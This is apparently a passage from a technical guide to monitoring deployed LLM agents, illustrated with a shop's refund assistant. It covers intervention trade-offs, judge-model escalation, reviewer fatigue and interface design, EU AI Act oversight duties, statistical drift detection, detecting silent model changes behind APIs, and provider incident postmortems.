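Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

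p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In a 50-task pilot with Qwen3 8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time. Out of 100 tasks, intervention would then rescue about 11 and ruin about 6. The full test on 202 tasks also showed a gain, though a smaller one of 2.8 points.

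A pilot like this is a good idea before switching on any automatic response, but 50 tasks may be too few. An agent with an 11% success rate completes only five or six of them, so the 56% is rough. Some of the "ruined" runs would probably have failed on a second attempt anyway. Running the agent twice without the monitor would show how much of d is ordinary variation.

The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate the critic's performance, since the held-out data came from only 21 tasks. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B succeeded 51% of the time with the critic's interventions and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. The critic's timing therefore added little, and both results were below the 57% the agent achieved without interventions.

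If a team can run each task twice, it may do better to let both runs finish without intervening and then pick one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that perfect selection between two runs would add 7 to 11 points on HotpotQA, while intervening only in runs that were going to fail would add 4 to 8. These figures are upper limits because no perfect selector exists.

### Which failing runs can still be saved?

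The decision to intervene in a run should depend on how much intervening would change the outcome. A run with a 90% chance of failure may be easy to rescue or impossible to rescue. For example, an agent may be likely to get a refund wrong because it read the wrong policy, or because the store has no electronics policy. A stronger model could help only in the first case.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this difference in ALFWorld, which can replay a run exactly. They returned the agent to the same point several times and tried letting it continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%. No threshold on the failure score separated these two groups of cases.

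Calibration doesn't solve this, because it changes the scores without changing their order. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions did not improve. Training the same predictor on the results of intervening, instead of on failure, removed about four fifths of the loss from bad decisions.

They then tried this on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model.

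| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose the action with the best predicted result | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

Fewer handovers led to more successes, which is a strong argument for training on the results of actions. But the absolute benefit was small. The study scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small deductions for handovers and steps, and the best policy scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately. The advantage over failure-based decisions also nearly disappeared on two question-answering benchmarks, where the only help available was the same model checking its own work.

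The shop could collect such data by replaying old refunds in a test system with a fake payment tool. It wouldn't need to try every action at every point. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain after trying a quarter of the extra actions.

### Escalating to a judge model

Like the probe cascades described earlier, an agent monitor can call a judge model only when something looks odd. Dubey simulated this, first assuming that the judge would detect 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 2% of good cases. The system caught 82% as many failures as a judge that reads every step, with about 8% of the calls.

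Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on recorded runs. It detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of good cases. When these rates replaced the simulation's optimistic guess about the judge, the system still saved nearly all the calls, but its share of the detection fell from 82% to 43%.

The judge and the monitor missed different kinds of failure. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the runs with corrupted context, while the monitor caught all of the corrupted runs in that collection. A shop should measure its judge separately on each kind of failure, because an average of 55% is a poor guide to whether the judge would notice that a refund was based on the wrong policy.

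### Abstaining on the wrong tasks

Abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers even when the system chooses at random which tasks to skip, so a useful monitor has to do better than random abstention. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) makes this comparison for an agent with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The monitor abstained after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result.

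In the first scoring, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly fell from 56% to 33%, while random abstention would have lowered it only to 37%. But this scoring compared answers with short task descriptions that didn't contain the correct values, so Gurram wrote a program that recomputes what the tools should have returned and used it to rescore 475 of the 600 tasks.

Without the monitor, the agent got 331 of the 475 tasks wrong, or 70%. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks. If it had chosen them at random, the unmonitored agent would have got about 130 of them wrong, but it got only 100 wrong. The counts also imply that the monitored agent gave 83 fewer wrong answers and 103 fewer right answers than the unmonitored one.

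Several things went wrong:

- **The number check misfired.** It treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. By the original scoring, only 24% of its abstentions fell on tasks that the unmonitored agent got wrong, less than half the overall error rate.
- **Many errors looked normal.** A request for the weather in the wrong city runs without an error. When Gurram inserted mistakes like this, the tool-error rule fired on 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without the mistake.
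- **Some answers had no tool results behind them.** The agent sometimes invented a result without calling any tool, which left the monitor nothing to compare.
- **The two runs differed by chance.** Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of the scores, so an error in the monitored run didn't always have a counterpart in the other.

The last point means that the monitor may not be worse than random, but there is no sign that it is better. Its number check resembles Dubey's check, which recomputes a total and raised no false alarms. However, Dubey's check computes a specified total, while the monitor's check reacts to any number in the text.

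Many tool calls failed because the agent's instructions named the tools but not the fields that each tool expected. Adding the fields raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 28% to 55%, and the tool-error rule then fired on 2.7% of runs. If one kind of alarm keeps sounding, it is usually better to fix the cause than to keep abstaining.

### What people miss when they check an agent

Real reviewers miss many errors, although the earlier cost example assumed a reviewer who always finds them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

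Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had fixed a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

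If the shop's reviewers caught 39% of errors, the expected gain from reviewing an $80 refund would fall from $17.60 to about $6.90, less than the $10 the review costs. Reviewers should catch more than that after an alarm, because they know to look for a problem. Participants in the study readily identified faulty code when a visible check had failed. But they had no reason to doubt those failures, whereas the shop's employees will soon learn that most of their alarms are false.

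The effect of a visible failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall the participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

The effect of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. Still, the shop could easily give reviewers similar feedback by telling them which of their approvals later turned out to be wrong.

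Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, varies with who is reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, and some of the strongest evidence came from paid online workers with little reason to be careful. A returns specialist may therefore do better than these experiments suggest, provided the shop allows enough time.

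### What a reviewer should see

Giving people the full record of a run doesn't work well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants saw every action with summaries and screenshots, and found the record repetitive and slow to read. When they worked with the agent on a question about the cost of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

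One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart had only two. An employee who reads only the refund assistant's account of what it did could make the same mistake, so the screen should show the order record.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then built an interface around the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

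With 12 people per study, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The results do suggest that a tidy screen can make reviewers quicker and more certain without making them right more often. For the headphones, a useful screen might contain:

- the proposed action, a refund of $80;
- the purchase date and product type, taken directly from the order system;
- the text of both policies, with the time limits visible;
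- the reason for the alarm, such as "two policies scored almost the same".

Seeing the agent's answer first may sway the employee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring bias, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before making their own. The shop could ask the employee to decide from the date and the policies, then show the agent's answer. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for expensive refunds.

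### How many alarms can one person check?

The monitor in the previous section raised 63 alarms per 1,000 refunds. If a careful check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes more than ten hours. An employee with less time has to hurry or skip some, and when most alarms are false, approving everything starts to look sensible. In agent systems, this alarm fatigue often takes the form of approval fatigue, where users keep clicking "approve" so that the agent can continue.

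Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable by the 50th review and reaches the minimum at the 65th. A language model scored 125 possible actions of a coding agent for risk, and Turan varied how many went to the reviewer.

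| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in all three cases. As Turan says, this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the exact percentages don't describe real people. No human study in this area has measured how quickly people tire when they approve agent actions. The simulation illustrates why a team should plan its alarm threshold and staffing together, because each unnecessary alarm uses attention that a real one may need.

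Reviewer overload is hard to see from the outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it can begin long before a failure gets through, and that reviewers may gradually lose the skills they need. The shop can test for overload by adding a few old refunds with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. An approval rate close to 100%, or review times of a few seconds, would also suggest overload.

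### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act mentions automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The systems must record events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. After release, providers must collect and analyse performance data and report serious incidents to the authorities.

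The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies can find the date that applies to their high-risk system in the current consolidated text of the Act.

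## How are slow or hidden changes noticed across many calls?

A monitor that checks one refund at a time can miss a fault that makes every refund slightly more likely to go wrong. If the shop's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, nearly all replies look the same as before, and any single mistake could have happened before the rise. Detecting the rise requires comparing many calls from one period with many from another.

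OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change that showed up only across many calls. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. A "little goblin" in one answer is harmless, so no check on a single call would flag it. Months later, OpenAI found that a personality setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. An internet trend would have spread more evenly across settings. The cause was a training reward for the Nerdy style that favoured metaphors with creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without that setting.

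### Comparing two windows

A monitor measures drift by comparing a diagnostic's values in two sets of calls. The reference window covers a period when the system worked well, and the current window covers recent calls. A statistical test then estimates how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance.

A permutation test checks whether two groups of calls differ by more than chance would explain, without assuming that the values follow a bell curve. Suppose the average log-probability per token was −0.20, −0.21 and −0.22 in three reference replies, and −0.29, −0.30 and −0.31 in three current ones. The two group averages differ by 0.09. There are 20 ways to split the six numbers into two groups of three, and two of them give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. With 24 calls in each window there are trillions of possible splits, so software tries a random selection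 of them.

Before running such a test, the shop has to choose how long a window to test and what to compare it with. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, and a difference between Sunday and Monday may only reflect different customers. If the reference window is always yesterday, a slow decline can go unnoticed because each day looks like the one before. A fixed reference catches slow declines but goes out of date. False alarms add up here too, since an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 a year.

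### What changed?

The shop can narrow down the cause of a shift in live traffic by sending the same test inputs every day, some directly to the model and some through the whole refund assistant.

| What changed | Fixed prompt, model alone | Fixed question, whole system | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | Steady | Steady | Shifts |
| Documents in the store | Steady | Shifts if the search returns them | Shifts |
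| Instructions, tools or settings | Steady | Shifts | Shifts |
| Model, or the machines that run it | Shifts | Usually shifts | Usually shifts |

The second and third rows look alike, so the shop should also run its fixed questions against a frozen copy of the document store. If the answers from the frozen copy stay the same while those from the live store change, a change in the documents caused the difference.

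None of these comparisons can detect concept drift, in which the correct answer to a question changes. If the shop extends its limit for electronics from 30 days to 45 but nobody updates the stored policy, the questions, the system and all its diagnostics stay the same, but answers that used to be right are now wrong. Someone has to compare the answers with the new rule to find the problem.

### Detecting a new model from one token

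A business that rents a model can't see when the provider changes it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a very cheap way to find out, which works wherever the provider returns log-probabilities:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output.
2. Record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and repeat this to build up each window.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each window. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
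4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences.
5. Use a permutation test to check whether the result could be chance.

If the average for "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and the average for "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.10, the result is (0.12 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.11. Averages are needed because the numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, for instance when the server processes the request alongside different requests from other customers.

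One unrelated letter is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models and compared the method with two others. The first uses 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark, and the second compares longer written replies.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
|---|---|---|
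| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Longer replies | 0.67 | $146 |

The costs use GPT-4.1's prices. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so filling a window of 24 requests takes a day. The method's lead over the algebra questions in average AUROC is within the margin of error, but the method is much better at detecting small changes. It detected a single step of fine-tuning, in which one training conversation adjusts the weights slightly. It also detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions detected removal only at about one in 16. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step changed a model's weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

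The team then monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect them to stay the same, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The team couldn't confirm how many of the 37 were real, because the providers it contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details. But false alarms should be rare, because the rule for live monitoring required both a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and an average shift of at least 1 in the log-probabilities, a factor of 2.7 in probability. The rule would probably have missed changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. It could also have missed gradual drift, because it compared each day with the one before.

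### When the service returns only text

Many providers don't return log-probabilities, so the same group developed a second method. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest raw score, or logit. A small change in the model doesn't show in the text if one token is clearly ahead, because the software still picks that token. If two tokens are tied, tiny fluctuations in the calculation decide which one appears, and a small change in the model can break the tie so that the same token appears consistently.

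The effect follows from how temperature works. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

p₁ ÷ p₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂) ÷ T)

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits and T is the temperature. Suppose a change in the model moves two tied tokens apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is 1.01, so the split goes from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, and detecting that would take many thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the second token practically disappears. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a tied prompt grows without limit in almost every case, while the signal from an untied prompt vanishes.

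A program finds border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes three samples from each of five prompts. One prompt wouldn't be enough, because three samples from an even split all match a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is 1 in 1,024.

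The method had an AUROC of 0.90 on altered open-weight models, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier method that needs only text reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. A daily check of 53 endpoints over 23 days identified eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of them in its changelog, where it said it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received the new model's answers.

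These endpoints were all inexpensive. The method failed on two that hide the model's reasoning, because this also hides the first output token. Developers can't switch off GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, so it would probably pose the same problem.

Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers got worse. One of the 37 changes was probably only a different way of displaying the same tokens. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin argues that small changes are fine if providers disclose them so that customers can check their own applications. An alarm from either method gives the shop a reason to rerun its refund tests.

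### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Providers can also overlook changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains why Claude had given worse answers for several weeks.

| Bug | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
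| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | 4 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while most saw nothing unusual.

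A workaround that engineers added for a related fault in December 2024 had hidden the compiler bug. In August they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with the change made that day.

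Averages are a poor way to find faults like these. If misrouted requests were answered correctly 10 percentage points less often, average accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points with 0.8% of traffic misrouted, and by 1.6 points with 16% misrouted. A test with 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points, so even the larger drop would be hard to distinguish from noise. An outside check that sent one request an hour could also easily have missed the early phase. If each request had a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 24 requests sent in a day did.

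Anthropic responded with evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken versions of the serving software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously in production. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment and promised better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy.

### When the model stays the same and the product gets worse

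A similar episode followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the model:

- **Reasoning effort.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
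- **Shorter replies.** On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It removed this four days later.

The API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected, so a monitor that sent it fixed prompts would have found nothing wrong. Only tests of the whole product could have detected these faults. Token use might have hinted at the second fault, because Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster.

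Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set for every change to that prompt. It says it will gradually introduce changes that could affect quality, and have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

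OpenAI's Codex team had a harder case, because several things had changed at once and its main product metrics showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team tested the possible causes separately. The team ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them. Tests of past software versions and prompts found no decline. Users had also connected more tools to the agent, and more of their sessions ran long enough for the agent to summarise and clear its history, which makes it less accurate.

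The team found no single large cause, and it seems to have missed at least one fault. Fitch reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a change released on 1 October 2025 was still causing trouble when he filed a bug report on 8 January 2026. The change produced no obvious error messages.

### Variance and severity in an unfinished agent system

Averages can also hide a problem in a small category of requests. If 95% of the shop's refunds are routine and the other 5% are disputes, with accuracies of 99% and 60%, overall accuracy is 97%. If accuracy on disputes then falls to 40%, overall accuracy drops only to 96%.

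*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking at the variance within each category as well as the average. A category that scores 80% every week is predictable, whereas one that alternates between 100% and 60% has the same average and needs investigation.

The monitor converts each run's result to a z-score using the mean and standard deviation of all the other runs. Suppose five similar refunds cost 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30 cents. If all five are included, the mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 9.0, so the 30-cent run has a z-score of only 1.8, which falls below a threshold of 2 and isn't flagged. The other four have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives the 30-cent run a z-score of about 24.

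Boston and colleagues tested their monitors on an agent that audits company documents. The agent had two known defects: it read every document as an invoice, and the step that should compare documents never received the other documents. The researchers ran it 220 times, 100 of them on documents with a deliberately inserted error, and measured how much the number of findings varied between runs using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

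| Type of monitor | Findings per run | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether extracted data matches the document | 45.7 | 0.02 |
| Looks for unusual completeness or timing | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Checks that the agent processed every listed document | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A coefficient near zero means the same thing happens in every run, which suggests a defect in how the system was built. The first monitor had indeed found such a defect, the invoice one. The second type of monitor's coefficient of 1.25 adds little information beyond how often it fired. It fired in 41% of runs, and any alarm that fires once in 41% of runs and never in the rest has a coefficient of about 1.2.

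Variance did not separate runs with an inserted error from clean ones, though Boston and colleagues had expected it to. The agent misread every document in the same way, so an extra mistake in one of them made no visible difference. A team whose agent has a constant fault like this should repair it first, because the team's monitors probably can't detect subtler faults until then.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings, too many for a person to read, so the researchers ranked them by severity on a scale adapted from a US military safety standard. The refund examples here are invented.

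| Level | Consequence | Response | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is unreliable | Stop and escalate at once | The agent pays every refund twice |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them | The agent approves a late refund |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Track automatically and check a sample | The reply leaves out the delivery time |
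| L4, negligible | Almost none | Handle automatically or postpone | The reply has an extra blank line |

The ranking sent 243 findings to people, all at L2. Of those, 220 came from an error in the test, which had counted hidden files as documents the agent should have read. The ranking reduced the workload, but each monitor had a fixed severity level from the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether the remaining 23 findings were the ones that most deserved attention. The full method also uses how likely a failure is to recur and how much of the system it affects, but the researchers didn't test those factors.

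### Has quality fallen, or only the traffic changed?

A business with heavy traffic will constantly find statistically significant shifts, most of which won't matter. Naveed and colleagues look to the application and business layer, where a team can see whether a shift has practical importance.

A change in the mix of requests is a common cause of a drop in overall accuracy. Suppose the assistant handles 98% of routine refunds and 80% of disputes correctly. If disputes rise from 20% of requests to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 94.4% to 90.8%, even though the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before. Recalculating this month's result with last month's mix gives 94.4% again, which shows that the change in mix caused the drop. Undoing last week's software update won't help, but the shop may want to send more disputes to employees because more customers are getting wrong answers.

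This calculation requires the accuracy for each kind of request, and measuring that requires labels. The shop can have an employee label a small random sample of refunds every week. The sample has to include refunds that raised no alarm, because those contain the errors the monitor misses. It should also include extra disputes, which the shop then weights back to their true share. Estimating each slice's accuracy from token entropy can help the shop decide where more labels would be most useful.

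Small samples are only enough to detect large changes. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, the shop needs about 140 labelled cases in each period, but for a fall from 95% to 93% it needs about 2,200. CUSUM, which adds up evidence from week to week, can help detect small, lasting declines. The old refunds used to test reviewers for overload are also useful, because an apparent decline may only mean that the employee has become stricter.

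| Diagnostics | Labelled accuracy | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Steady | Harmless change in traffic or wording | Update the reference window and recalibrate the thresholds |
| Shift | Falls | Real decline, or a harder mix of requests | Compare like with like, then rerun the fixed tests |
| Steady | Falls | Confident mistakes, or a rule that has changed | Read the wrong answers and check the documents |

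As with thresholds, the shop should update its reference window only once the labels show that the assistant handled recent refunds as well as before.
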